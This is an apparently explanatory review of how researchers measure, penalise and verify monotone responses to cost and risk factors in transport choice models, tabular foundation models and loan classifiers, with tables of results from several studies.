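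To correct this, they added a penalty to training. At each training trip, the penalty takes the slope of each option's probability with respect to its own cost and time. It ignores slopes with the expected sign and adds up the others:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_n \sum_{(i,d)} \max\!\left(0, \frac{\partial P_i}{\partial x_d}(x_n)\right).$$

The second sum covers each option *i* and its own costs and times $x_d$, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, strong regularity in Chicago rose to 99.0% and weak regularity to 99.9%, while the log-likelihood improved slightly to −1,344.3. Two other versions of the penalty, based on the slopes of the utilities and of the log-likelihood, worked almost as well.

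The plain network's score also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. A developer who trains one network may therefore get a much better or worse response than the average suggests, even though the runs fit the data about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem as underspecification.

### Small samples and expensive trips

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment under two harder conditions. In the first, they trained and tuned the models on only 1,000 trips and tested them on another 500. In the second, they sorted 10,000 trips by cost and tested the models on the most expensive fifth. For Chicago, they sorted by driving cost, which averaged $6.98 in the cheaper trips and $15.95 in the test trips. For London, they write that they also sorted by driving cost, but their summary statistics show that they used the public transport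 fare, with a cut-off at £2.90.

The table gives the results for the penalty on probability slopes.

| Test | Strong regularity, plain | Strong regularity, penalised | Log-likelihood, plain | Log-likelihood, penalised | Log-likelihood, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, main | 88.8% | 99.0% | −1,351.9 | −1,344.3 | −1,426.3 |
| London, main | 95.0% | 99.4% | −1,292.0 | −1,288.6 | −1,366.9 |
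| Chicago, small sample | 66.4% | 98.5% | −375.1 | −367.9 | −380.2 |
| London, small sample | 90.4% | 99.9% | −322.6 | −328.8 | −331.2 |
| Chicago, expensive trips | 31.7% | 85.7% | −1,356.1 | −1,243.5 | −2,025.7 |
| London, expensive trips | 18.5% | 96.8% | −1,137.9 | −1,110.4 | −1,301.6 |

The paper summarises the gains as about 20 percentage points for small samples and about 65 for expensive trips, but the results differed greatly between the cities. With small samples, strong regularity rose by 32 points in Chicago and by less than 10 in London, where this version of the penalty also made the fit worse. The version based on utilities did not worsen the fit there.

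On London's expensive trips, the plain network's weak regularity was only 20.7%, meaning it predicted that 79% of travellers would be more likely to use public transport if the fare rose. A city that used this network to plan a fare rise would therefore expect to gain passengers. The network still fitted those trips better than logit, and its accuracy was almost the same (77.7% against 78.0%), so a developer who checked only fit and accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

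The Chicago results show that a model can get the direction right and still forecast poorly. Logit's strong regularity on the expensive trips was 98.4%, but it fit the data far worse than either network did. A straight line can slope the right way but be much too steep or too shallow when an analyst extends it to unfamiliar costs.

### Flat responses and wrong-way responses

A model that ignores cost can also achieve a perfect weak score. The clearest example is a version of TasteNet, which keeps the logit formula but uses a neural network to set each traveller's coefficients from characteristics such as age and income. An analyst can then impose a hard constraint that rules out positive cost coefficients instead of penalising them.

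Feng and colleagues tried two such constraints. The "ReLU" version leaves negative coefficients unchanged and sets positive ones to zero. The exponential version converts every coefficient to a negative number. The table shows the results for these and other models in the main Chicago experiment.

| Model | Falls | Flat | Rises | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | −1,426.3 |
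| Plain network | 88.8% | 3.4% | 7.8% | −1,351.9 |
| Network, penalty on wrong-way slopes | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% | −1,344.3 |
| Network, penalty on the size of utility slopes | 70.6% | 5.0% | 24.4% | −1,362.0 |
| TasteNet, no constraint | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | −1,438.3 |
| TasteNet, ReLU constraint | 42.6% | 57.4% | 0.0% | −1,463.0 |
| TasteNet, exponential constraint | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | −1,439.7 |

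The ReLU version has 100% weak regularity, but it predicts no response to cost for more than half of travellers. The constraint was unnecessary here, since TasteNet without it responded correctly for almost everyone. It may have done harm because a traveller's coefficient can get stuck at zero. Once it reaches zero, small adjustments to the ReLU's input leave it there, so that traveller's choices no longer help training restore the response. The exponential version avoids this problem because its coefficients can approach zero but never reach it.

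The fourth row shows a different kind of penalty, which computer scientists often use to make networks less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. It adds up the squares of all the slopes, including those with the right sign. Even at the low strength used for the table, it left more travellers with wrong-way responses than the plain network did. When Feng and colleagues made the penalty very strong, the demand curves became almost flat. As a result, weak regularity approached 100%, which would look like success on its own, but strong regularity approached zero.

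Neither score measures the size of the responses. *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects*, a 2025 study of travel in New York, plots histograms of how strongly time and cost affect utility across all the travellers in its sample.

### Does the score measure individuals or the market?

Feng and colleagues say that their score requires only aggregate regularity, which leaves room for individuals who behave irrationally. The formula does something else. It checks each traveller's slope separately and then counts how many pass, so a model reaches 100% only if every traveller responds as expected. A test of aggregate demand would average the slopes first and then check the result once:

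$$\mathbf{1}\!\left\{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta P_n}{\Delta c_n} < \varepsilon\right\}.$$

The two tests can disagree. In the earlier example of three travellers and five prices, average demand fell at every step although one traveller's demand rose throughout. The market can also respond the wrong way while most individuals respond correctly. If a higher fare lowers 60 travellers' probability of taking the train by 1 percentage point each and raises 40 others' by 5 points each, average demand rises by 1.4 points. The score is then 60%, which does not show that average demand moved in the wrong direction.

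The claim is correct only in the sense that the score is a percentage, and an analyst may decide that 95% is good enough. But the penalty also applies to individuals, and it pushes every slope with the wrong sign towards zero, even if the market's overall response is already right.

Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2025), in *Incorporating domain knowledge in deep neural networks for discrete choice models*, used a 1998 Swiss survey in which people chose between a train, a car and the Swissmetro, a proposed new rail service. One of their networks computed each option's utility separately, from that option's own time and cost and the traveller's characteristics. When they raised the Swissmetro's price, its predicted market share fell as expected. But when they checked individual travellers at prices from 50% to 150% of the original, 8.1% of the slopes had the wrong sign.

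The market curves could also violate regularity. A standard network predicted that the Swissmetro's market share would rise as its price increased from 50% to 80% of the current level, then fall at higher prices. This error would matter to a company considering a large discount.

### Are the travellers irregular, or the model?

A wrong-way response could reflect travellers who really do prefer higher prices. Feng and colleagues suggest that such travellers exist, because their penalised networks, which can still break the rule, fitted better than TasteNets that could not. In Chicago, however, the better fit more likely comes from the full network's greater flexibility. The penalised network predicted a wrong-way response for only 0.1% of travellers, so its advantage cannot come from many travellers who prefer higher prices. It also fitted better than a TasteNet with no constraint.

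Haj-Yahia and colleagues tested the question more directly with simulated travellers, all of whom disliked higher costs and longer journeys. They generated 100 datasets of 10,000 choices and trained a network on each. On average, a network gave time and cost opposite effects for 7.6% of the test cases, which means one of the two had the wrong sign. No simulated traveller behaved that way, so these violations came from fitting a flexible model to a limited number of noisy choices. A moderate penalty brought the share close to zero with almost no loss of fit.

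This shows that an analyst needs other evidence, such as repeated choices by the same people, before concluding that a network's violations of the law of demand reflect real exceptions. Some of the violations in Chicago or London may still be real exceptions.

### Other penalties and constraints

Feng and colleagues applied their slope penalty only at real trips in the training data, which may be why their network still had trouble with expensive trips in Chicago. Haj-Yahia and colleagues also created artificial cases at regular intervals across the range of each time and cost variable. They filled in the other inputs by averaging real cases with similar values.

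They also penalised cross-effects in the wrong direction. If the train becomes more expensive, the car and the Swissmetro should not lose passengers. With three options, this is a separate requirement, because the train and one of its competitors can both lose passengers. The table shows some of the violation rates for the standard network.

| Change | Response with the wrong sign | Plain network | Penalised network |
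|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro price rises | Swissmetro gains | 20.6% | 1.2% |
| Swissmetro price rises | Car loses | 31.1% | 9.2% |
| Car cost rises | Car gains | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| Train price rises | Car loses | 47.8% | 7.4% |

Cross-effects were harder to correct, and a study that checks only how an option's cost affects demand for that same option would miss errors in them. Average test loss rose from 0.679 to 0.688, still well below logit's 0.762, while accuracy rose from 70.0% to 71.4%.

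*DIM* criticises slope penalties because they look only at local changes and don't compare them with an overall trend. But its own penalty compares cases that differ in all their inputs at once, so a low penalty is no evidence about the effect of cost alone.

Hard constraints remove the need to choose a penalty strength, but Haj-Yahia and colleagues warn that a rigid model may satisfy them by neutralising the input that causes violations. This seems to have happened to the ReLU version of TasteNet. Salvadé and Hillel keep the constraint but allow more flexible shapes. Their method builds a separate curve for each input from short polynomial pieces and can require the curve never to rise. Because they know the formula for each curve, they can check its direction over the whole range, as with a logit coefficient. On two datasets of real travel choices, these models fitted better than conventional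 ones in 35 of 36 comparisons. Some versions use steps, as decision trees do, so they would fail a strong regularity test with a very small change in cost, even if demand falls at every step.

### When a negative coefficient is not enough

Fixing a coefficient controls an input's effect only if the input doesn't enter the model anywhere else. In *DeepLogit*, Oon, Mepparambath and Feng (2025) studied how passengers in Singapore choose between public transport routes, using smart-card records of about 4.5 million journeys from one weekday. They described each route by its travel time, fare, walking time and number of transfers. Their logit model predicted 75% of choices correctly. They fixed its fare coefficient at −1 as a unit of measurement, so they assumed the negative sign rather than estimating it from the data.

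They then added squares and products of the inputs. In this larger model, the fare coefficient was positive, at 0.28 or 0.68 depending on which other inputs they included. They took this as a loss of interpretability. A positive coefficient does not by itself show that a higher fare attracts passengers, because the fare also affects utility through the added terms. An unconstrained transformer, a more complex kind of network, had a negative fare coefficient of −0.09. The sign was a poor guide to the model's behaviour, because predicted demand still rose with the fare just above the minimum of S$0.92.

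Oon and colleagues fixed all four coefficients at their logit values in a constrained model to keep them interpretable. The coefficient on walking time was −2.89, but the model still predicted that routes would become more attractive as walking time increased, up to about 15 minutes.

The number of parameters explains how this can happen. The model has 97 inputs, four of which describe the route. The other 93 supply 93 linear terms and 4,371 squares and products. The four route inputs supply four linear terms and ten squares and products among themselves. Together these make 4,478, exactly the number of parameters that the paper reports. The constraint therefore removed the products that combined route inputs with other inputs, but left ten terms that involve only the route inputs. The effect of walking time on utility is then

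$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \ln w} = -2.89 + 2\gamma_{ww}\ln w + \sum_k \gamma_{wk} z_k ,$$

where *w* is walking time, the $z_k$ are the other three route inputs on the model's logarithmic scale, and the γs are coefficients that training can set freely. The fixed number is only the first term, and the others can outweigh it. The economists who adopted the translog function had the same difficulty.

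Oon and colleagues suggest that passengers accept a longer walk to reach a rail station instead of a nearby bus stop. They also found that, in two models without fixed coefficients, a longer ride made a route more likely to be chosen for journeys under 40 minutes. They attribute this to passengers who take indirect routes to run errands within Singapore's 45-minute free transfer window. Both explanations are plausible, but neither means that passengers like walking or sitting on a bus. If the first is right, the model's estimated effect of walking includes the appeal of rail, and a planner who moved a station entrance further away would get the wrong forecast. One test would be to add an input for whether each route uses rail, let it interact with walking time, and check whether the predicted preference for longer walks disappears.

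## Tabular foundation models and the price of a trip

Feng and colleagues trained their networks on the travel surveys they wanted to model. Developers of a tabular foundation model instead train it once, on a huge number of other tables, and analysts can then apply it to a new table without further training.

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) describes the basic task as filling in the missing values of one column using the others. For a travel survey, the analyst supplies thousands of recorded trips, called the context, that include the traveller's choice, along with new trips where that column is blank. The model processes both sets together and returns probabilities for the blanks, much as a language model continues a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. In June 2026, Google released a model of this kind, which *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and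 Das, 2026) describes as available in the company's BigQuery database service.

Tabular foundation models are often trained on artificial tables. Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *MITRA*, trained Amazon's model Mitra entirely on tables generated from random chains of cause and effect and from decision trees. The model learned to predict hidden answers in some rows from the other rows. In these tables, an output may rise or fall with any column, and nothing marks a column as a price. The trips in its context are therefore Mitra's only evidence that travellers dislike higher costs.

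Tabular foundation models also have difficulty predicting choices between options. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, Liu and Zhang (2026) explain that these models treat each row as a separate case, but a choice depends on comparing several options, and one person's choices share the same tastes. When they applied TabPFN, another such model, directly to records of yogurt purchases, it predicted poorly. After they reorganised the table to reflect these links, it beat the standard method. They still consider conventional choice models essential for predicting outcomes under different conditions, such as a new price.

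### Raising the cost by one per cent of its range

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, ran a sign check on Mitra. They raised the cost of one option by 1% of its observed range, ran Mitra again and checked whether the predicted probability of choosing that option fell. They did this on the Swissmetro survey described above, with 10,719 choices, and on a random 10,000 trips from the London survey that Feng and colleagues had used.

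It fell for 90.3% of the Swiss observations but only 50.8% of the London ones. A logit model scored 100% on both because the researchers had constrained its cost coefficient to be negative. However, Mitra predicted more choices correctly, with 77.7% against logit's 63.7% on the Swiss data and 74.2% against 69.8% on the London data.

A flat response fails this strict test, so the responses for the other 49.2% of London observations could be flat, in the wrong direction, or a mixture of the two. Flat responses are plausible because the step was small and Mitra learned partly from decision trees, whose outputs change only at thresholds.

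Random variation is another possible cause. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in a longer paper, *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, that Mitra gives different predictions when prepared twice with the same data. When they raised London public transport fares by 10%, Mitra's predicted share for public transport rose by 0.24 percentage points in one run and fell by 0.06 in another. If the predictions before and after a price change come from separate runs, a model that ignores price will score about 50% by chance. The first paper does not say whether it used separate runs.

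In the longer paper, a 10% rise in driving costs increased Mitra's predicted share for driving in London by 0.98 points, and a 50% rise increased it by 2.08 points. Many individual responses must therefore have gone the wrong way, so flat responses and noise cannot explain everything.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to correlations in the data. If wealthier travellers tend to make expensive trips and also strongly prefer certain ways of travelling, Mitra may associate an option's high cost with a high probability of choosing it. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is plausible for London, where the inputs listed in the longer paper do not include income. The London costs also come from a separate cost model, as Yun and colleagues describe, so they may be closely correlated with trip length.

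But wealth is a less convincing explanation for a third dataset in the longer paper, which comes from an experiment where people chose between three wearable devices. Researchers set the prices in such experiments, so wealthier participants should not systematically see more expensive devices. Yet when Wang and colleagues raised the price of one device by 10%, its predicted share rose by 2.97 points with Mitra and 4.37 points with TabPFN. The difficulty that Liu and Zhang describe may contribute, since these models have to infer from the context that the three price columns belong to three competing products.

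### Comparison with ordinary networks

The ordinary networks that Feng and colleagues trained scored 95.0% on strong regularity in London, far above Mitra's 50.8%. Both teams drew 10,000 trips from the same survey and used 70% of them for training, so sample size does not explain the gap. The networks' test was also somewhat stricter, since any fall, however small, counted as a pass in the Mitra audit.

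Other differences make the two figures hard to compare. Feng and colleagues used three options, different inputs and the average of ten trained networks, while the Mitra result comes from a single run with four options. The choice of test trips also matters a lot, since the ordinary networks scored only 18.5% on London's most expensive trips. A fair comparison would use the same trips, inputs, price step and threshold for both models.

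### The value of time

Transport planners often combine the effects of time and cost into a single number, the value of time. It is the amount of money that has the same effect on a traveller's choice as one unit of time:

$$\text{value of time} = \frac{\partial P_i/\partial t_i}{\partial P_i/\partial c_i} .$$

In a logit model with fixed coefficients, the factor $P_i(1-P_i)$ appears in both effects and cancels in their ratio, leaving $\beta_t/\beta_c$. For example, *Understanding Mode Choice Behavior of People with Disabilities* (2025) estimated, for travellers in Utah, coefficients of −0.0458 for each minute and −0.0023 for each cent. Their ratio is 19.9 cents per minute, or about $12 an hour. Governments use such values to decide whether the time saved by a new road or railway justifies its cost.

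Mitra has no coefficients, so Wang and colleagues estimated the effects of time and cost by changing each slightly. For the Swiss survey, the median value of travel time was 0.30 francs an hour, compared with published benchmarks of 50 to 100 francs and a logit estimate of 79.7. They conclude that Mitra is almost insensitive to travel time. A median near zero could also arise if nearly half of the individual values were negative.

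For London, the values were negative for 40% of public transport observations and 65% of driving observations. The median for driving was −£5.70 an hour. The median for public transport was £7.47, within the benchmark of £5 to £20 despite the negative values. The logit estimate for public transport was £1.76, below the benchmark, although both of its coefficients have the right sign.

Suppose we measure how one more minute and one more pound change the probability of taking a train. A positive value of time does not prove that both effects have the right sign.

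| Effect of one more minute | Effect of one more pound | Value of time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 points | −1 point | £12 an hour |
| +0.2 points | +1 point | £12 an hour |
| +0.2 points | −1 point | −£12 an hour |
| −0.2 points | +1 point | −£12 an hour |

The second row describes a traveller who prefers slow, expensive trains, yet the value of time is the same as in the first row. A negative value means that exactly one of the two signs is wrong, but it doesn't show which one, so the paper is mistaken when it states that a negative value implies a preference for longer, more expensive trips. Mitra therefore had both signs right for at most 35% of driving observations, since the positive values may include cases where both signs are wrong. Reporting the two signs separately would give the exact share.

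Ordinary neural networks, like foundation models, can produce negative values of time. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) found negative medians in networks trained on New York travel data.

### Adding Mitra's predictions to a logit model

To keep Mitra's accuracy without its price responses, Wang and colleagues built what they call an adapter. It adds a correction, based on Mitra's predicted probabilities, to the utilities of a logit model:

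$$V_k = \underbrace{\alpha_k + \beta_t t_k + \beta_c c_k}_{\text{logit}} + \underbrace{g_k(q)}_{\text{correction}} .$$

Here *q* is the list of probabilities that Mitra gives to the options, and $g_k$ is a small neural network. The first paper also included a term in the logarithm of Mitra's probability for option *k*, but the longer paper dropped it.

The researchers train the adapter in two stages. First, they set the correction to zero and fit an ordinary logit model, writing each time and cost coefficient as $-e^{\theta}$ so that it must be negative. Then they freeze those coefficients and train only the correction.

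Training both parts together would leave the cost coefficient poorly determined. If the cost of each option could be worked out exactly from Mitra's probabilities, adding 0.1 to $\beta_c$ and subtracting 0.1 times the cost from the correction would leave every prediction unchanged, so the data could not determine the coefficient. In practice, cost is only partly recoverable from the probabilities, but the average cost coefficient still shrank by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3 when Wang and colleagues trained both parts together on the travel datasets.

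In the first paper, the adapter correctly predicted 76.6% of the Swiss choices and 71.8% of the London choices, and it scored 100% on the cost test for both. It was nearly as accurate as Mitra on the Swiss choices, but on the London choices its improvement over logit was less than half of Mitra's.

Much of the Swiss gain came from testing the models on people they had already seen. Each respondent answered nine questions, and a random split of the answers put the same people in both the training and test sets. When the longer paper tested the models on new respondents, the adapter's advantage over logit fell from 12.6 points to 5.7. For London, it fell from 2.1 points to 1.5 with new households.

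The adapter keeps the logit model's value of time exactly, whether or not that value is right. For London public transport, it reproduces the logit model's estimate of £1.76 an hour, which falls outside the benchmark.

### What happens when Mitra sees the new price

The 100% score depends on how the researchers ran the test. When they raised a price, they kept Mitra's probabilities at their original values, so only the logit part of the adapter responded. The logit part's cost coefficient is negative by design, so the predicted probability had to fall. When they tested Mitra alone, they ran it again at the new price. If they had kept its probabilities fixed in that test too, its predictions would not have changed and it would have scored zero.

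Wang and colleagues argue that this is normal practice, because a planner changes one input and holds everything else fixed, including Mitra's output for each traveller. They add in the longer paper that rerunning Mitra would mean applying it to prices that nobody had faced.

However, Mitra's assessment is not a fixed characteristic like age. Mitra calculates it partly from the price, so keeping it fixed means combining the new fare with a prediction based on the old one. If the railway did raise its fare and then used the adapter on new trips, Mitra would see the new fare. A sign check of the whole adapter therefore means rerunning Mitra as well. The effect of cost on utility then has two parts:

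$$\frac{\partial V_k}{\partial c_k} = \beta_c + \sum_j \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial q_j}\,\frac{\partial q_j}{\partial c_k} .$$

The first part is always negative, but nothing constrains the sign of the second. A full rerun tests whether the second part ever outweighs the first.

Wang and colleagues did such a rerun for total demand. The table shows the percentage-point change in each option's predicted share when its cost rose by 10%.

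| Option with the higher cost | Adapter, Mitra's predictions fixed | Adapter, Mitra rerun | Mitra alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss train | −0.20 | −1.38 | −1.89 |
| Swissmetro | −0.95 | −5.99 | −6.33 |
| Swiss car | −0.65 | −1.66 | −1.27 |
| London public transport | −0.27 | −0.28 | −0.06 |
| London driving | −0.23 | +0.01 | +0.98 |

The direction was still right for four of the five options. For driving in London, the adapter's predicted share rose in eight of ten training runs, but the average rise was tiny. With a 50% cost increase, the share fell by 0.60 points, compared with 1.04 when Mitra's predictions were fixed. These are changes in total demand, so they do not show how many individual travellers responded the wrong way.

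After the rerun, the value of time was also no longer linked to the logit model's. The value changed by 26% for a typical London driving observation and by at least 142% for a tenth of them, on average across the training runs.

The size of the response matters as well as its direction. With Mitra's predictions fixed, the adapter forecast that a 10% price rise would reduce the Swissmetro's market share by about 1 percentage point. With Mitra rerun, it forecast a drop of about 6 points. Both forecasts pass a sign check, but they would lead to very different decisions about fares. Checking the forecasts would require data on how travellers responded to an actual price change.

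## Loan classifiers: searching for violations and proving there are none

If a bank refuses someone a loan, it should still refuse if only their income falls. A transport planner can tolerate a model that gets a few travellers wrong, but a lender may not be able to tolerate a model that breaks this rule for even one applicant. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), regulators impose requirements of this kind in credit scoring, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. A low violation rate does not meet such a requirement, so the lender needs to know whether any violation exists.

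This expectation applies to the decision rather than the score, so it is easier to satisfy. Suppose a bank grants loans to applicants who score at least 0.5, and one applicant's score rises from 0.30 to 0.40 when their income falls. The bank refuses the loan both times, so there is no violation. If the bank later lowers the threshold to 0.35, the same change in score becomes a violation. A lender that may change its threshold should therefore test the score, because a score that never moves the wrong way can't produce a violation at any threshold.

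### Why ordinary tests miss rare violations

Suppose a model violates the expectation only when three inputs each fall within a particular 2% of their range. If the inputs are independent and uniformly spread, about one in 125,000 random applicants meets all three conditions, so 5,000 random tests have only a 4% chance of finding the problem.

Violations in real models can be this hard to find. Christakis and colleagues tested whether a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal records ever predicted a lower risk for someone with more prior offences. They ran 5,000 tests ten times, with a different random seed each time, and found an average of 0.5 distinct violations per run, so at least five of the ten runs found none.

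Plotting the model's response to each input can also mislead. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained another network on COMPAS and picked one person from the data. When they varied each of four inputs separately, the predicted risk always moved in the right direction. Yet an otherwise identical record with lower values on these inputs had a higher predicted risk. If we lower the inputs one at a time to get from the first record to the second, at least one step must raise the risk, and that step ends at a combination of values the plots didn't cover.

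### Searching with a readable copy

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, developed a method that searches directly for violations. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works on a black box, such as a model a bank has bought from a supplier. They illustrate it with five loan applicants.

| Income ($1,000s) | Length of current contract | Loan |
|---|---|---|
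| 17.8 | 5 | None |
| 25 | 2 | None |
| 25.5 | 15 | Medium |
| 39 | 11 | Medium |
| 100 | 20 | High |

In these data, applicants with longer contracts never get smaller loans. A decision tree can fit all five cases and still break that pattern. For contracts shorter than 10, the example tree gives a high loan to anyone with an income of at least 30 and no loan to anyone else. For contracts of 10 or more, it gives a high loan to anyone with an income of at least 50 and a medium loan to anyone else. Someone with an income of 30 therefore gets a high loan with a contract of 9 but a medium loan with a contract of 10. Nobody in the data has both a short contract and an income above 30, so the data do not rule this out.

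An analyst can see this violation by reading the tree, but most models are not readable. Sharma and Wehrheim therefore make a readable copy and search that:

1. Run the black box on randomly generated applicants and a few from the training data, then train a decision tree to reproduce its answers.
2. Translate the tree into logical formulas for two applicants who are identical except that the second has a longer contract. Add the condition that the second gets a smaller loan, and give everything to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the formulas or establishes that none exist. For the tree above, it finds an income of 30 and contracts of 9 and 10.
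3. Obtain more candidate pairs by forbidding values that the solver has already used, or by forcing it down other branches of the tree.
4. Try the candidates on the black box. If one of them is a violation there too, stop. Otherwise, add the black box's answers to the training data wherever the tree got them wrong, train a new tree and repeat.

Because of the last step, every violation that the search reports is real. Finding none is much weaker evidence. Even if the solver proves that the tree has no violations, the black box may differ from the tree and still have some. For 7 of the 90 models in the experiment, the search ended at the first tree because the solver proved that it had no violations.

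They define "weak" monotonicity as the ordinary kind, with all other inputs fixed. Their "strong" version lets the other inputs vary, so nobody may get a smaller loan than anyone with a lower or equal income. Applicants with equal incomes must then get equal loans, so the model can use only income. The comparison below uses weak monotonicity.

### How many models the search caught

Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine types of model on each of ten public datasets, which had 205 to 32,561 records. Most datasets had several inputs with an expected direction. On census data, for example, the predicted chance of a high income should not fall with age, education, working hours or capital gains. They compared their search with two random methods. Adaptive random testing chose each new pair to be as different as possible from earlier ones, while property-based testing generated test cases with a standard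 tool. Each method could try about 1,000 pairs per model.

| Type of model | Models | Solver-guided search | Adaptive random testing | Property-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Neural network | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| LightGBM with monotone constraints | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine types | 90 | 68 | 58 | 42 |

The last three columns give the number of models in which each method found a violation. The most useful result is for LightGBM, a popular program for building ensembles of decision trees. Its constraints are supposed to rule out violations, but the search found some in two of the ten models, where both random methods found none. A developer who uses such a constraint should still test the resulting model.

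The search also missed violations in nine models where at least one random method found them, so at least 77 of the 90 models had violations. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate, and Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that the trees copied these models poorly. Nobody knows whether the remaining 13 models have violations.

The search was unnecessary for some models. On the census data, it retrained its tree an average of 37 times before finding a violation in the logistic regression, but anyone with access to the model could have found one by checking the signs of the four coefficients.

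The search took less time than either random method on every model. However, the number of pairs it tried excludes the queries used to train the first tree, which matters if a supplier charges for each query. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) later extended the approach to other properties that a user can specify.

### Rules that compare several runs

The COMPAS test comes from NOMOS, a more general tool that Christakis and colleagues built for rules written by users. The user specifies which inputs to compare, how to run the model and what should be true of the outputs, and NOMOS turns this into a program that generates random tests. Christakis and colleagues call a rule a *k*-safety property if checking it takes *k* runs of the model. The loan expectation takes two runs. Another rule takes 20 runs of a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program plays ten games from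 one starting position and ten from an easier one, and should land successfully at least as often from the easier one.

Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 rules for models trained on seven datasets, and NOMOS found violations of 26. Ten of the rules concerned German credit applications. The table gives the average number of distinct violations in 5,000 tests, assuming the expected directions are right.

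| Change to the application | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Larger loan requested | 0.0 | 122.3 |
| Smaller loan requested | 0.0 | 75.4 |
| Worse credit history | 78.1 | 8.0 |
| Better credit history | 122.8 | 31.2 |
| Longer employment | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| Shorter employment | 30.9 | 40.9 |
| Higher instalments relative to income | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lower instalments relative to income | 0.0 | 0.0 |
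| Promotion | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| Demotion | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The network was more accurate than the tree (78% versus 70%), but each broke six of the ten rules. NOMOS counts repeated violations only once, so these counts are not violation rates.

The rules come in equivalent pairs. If a promotion makes an applicant lose the loan, then a demotion would win it back. The network nevertheless had 47.9 violations for promotions and only 2.0 for demotions, because the tests start from real applicants and change one of their inputs. The choice of starting points can even determine whether a model appears to pass. On COMPAS, NOMOS found no case where removing felonies from a record raised the predicted risk, but both models had cases where adding felonies lowered it. Reversing any of those additions would raise the predicted risk, which violates the first rule.

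Six rules had no recorded violations in any model. For four of them, Christakis and colleagues found that the input in question almost never affected the outcome, which is why the models passed.

### Skipping runs that cannot matter

Thousands of tests can take a lot of computation if each one needs several runs of a large model. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) extends NOMOS with LAZ, a tool that skips unnecessary runs. In the loan test, a violation occurs when the model refuses the original application but grants the one with the lower income. If the model grants the original, LAZ can skip the second run.

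The order of the runs affects how many can be skipped. If a model grants 70% of applications, running the original first makes the second run unnecessary in 70% of tests, which saves 35% of all runs. Running the lower-income version first avoids a run only when the model refuses that version, which saves only about 15% of all runs. LAZ tries the possible orders on a tenth of the tests and uses the fastest for the rest.

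For rules with more runs, LAZ calculates the range of results still possible. Suppose that after 15 of the 20 spacecraft games, the program has landed six times from the harder position and twice from the easier one, with three easier games left. It can land at most five times from the easier position, so the rule has already failed and LAZ skips the last five games.

LAZ found the same number of violations as NOMOS with the same number of tests. Across the 32 rules, it skipped a median of 30% of the runs and completed a median of 33% more tests per second. It was slower for only one rule, by 2%. On the German credit models, it skipped 34.2% of runs. The tests are still random, so LAZ reduces the computation needed to look for a rare violation but doesn't make any one test more likely to find it.

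### Proving that no violation exists

For some models, an analyst can prove monotonicity without testing any applicants. Liu and colleagues do this for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output therefore follows straight segments as any one input changes.

Take a network with one unit, whose score for approving a loan depends on income *x*, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

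$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(3x - 1).$$

Below *x* = 1/3, the unit is off and the slope is zero. Above it, the unit is on and the slope is 2 × 3 = 6. The slope is never negative, so the score never falls as income rises. If the 2 were a −2, the slope would be −6 wherever the unit is on, and the score would fall as income rose above 1/3.

With more units, the slope depends on which of them are on. Let *y* be another input, also between 0 and 1, and add a second unit:

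$$f(x, y) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(3x - 1) - \text{ReLU}(4x + y - 3).$$

When on, the first unit adds 6 to the slope for income and the second subtracts 4. The score could fall as income rises only if the second unit were on without the first, which would make the slope −4. Because *y* is at most 1, the second unit turns on only at incomes above 0.5, where the first is always on. The slope can therefore only be 0, 6 or 2, so the score never falls as income rises.

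This proof depends on the range of *y*. If *y* could be 3, an applicant with an income of 0.1 would switch on the second unit but not the first, and a small rise in income would lower the score.

In general, the slope for input *j* in a network with one hidden layer is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, w_{ij}\, z_i ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is unit *i*'s weight on the input, $a_i$ is the weight on the unit's output, and $z_i$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. With 100 units there are $2^{100}$ combinations of on and off, too many to check separately. Liu and colleagues instead use a solver for mixed integer linear programming, a method for optimising over whole numbers and continuous quantities together. It finds the smallest slope that any input in the stated ranges can produce, ruling out large groups of combinations at once. If the smallest slope is zero or more,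 the network is monotone. The solver can also stop early once it has shown that the slope cannot be negative, even if it has not found the exact minimum.

Checking a network with 100 hidden units took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 cores. Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical with around 1,000 on/off variables, so they divide deep networks into blocks of two layers and check each block separately. If every block is monotone, so is the network. But this check can reject a monotone network, since two consecutive decreasing blocks form an increasing function.

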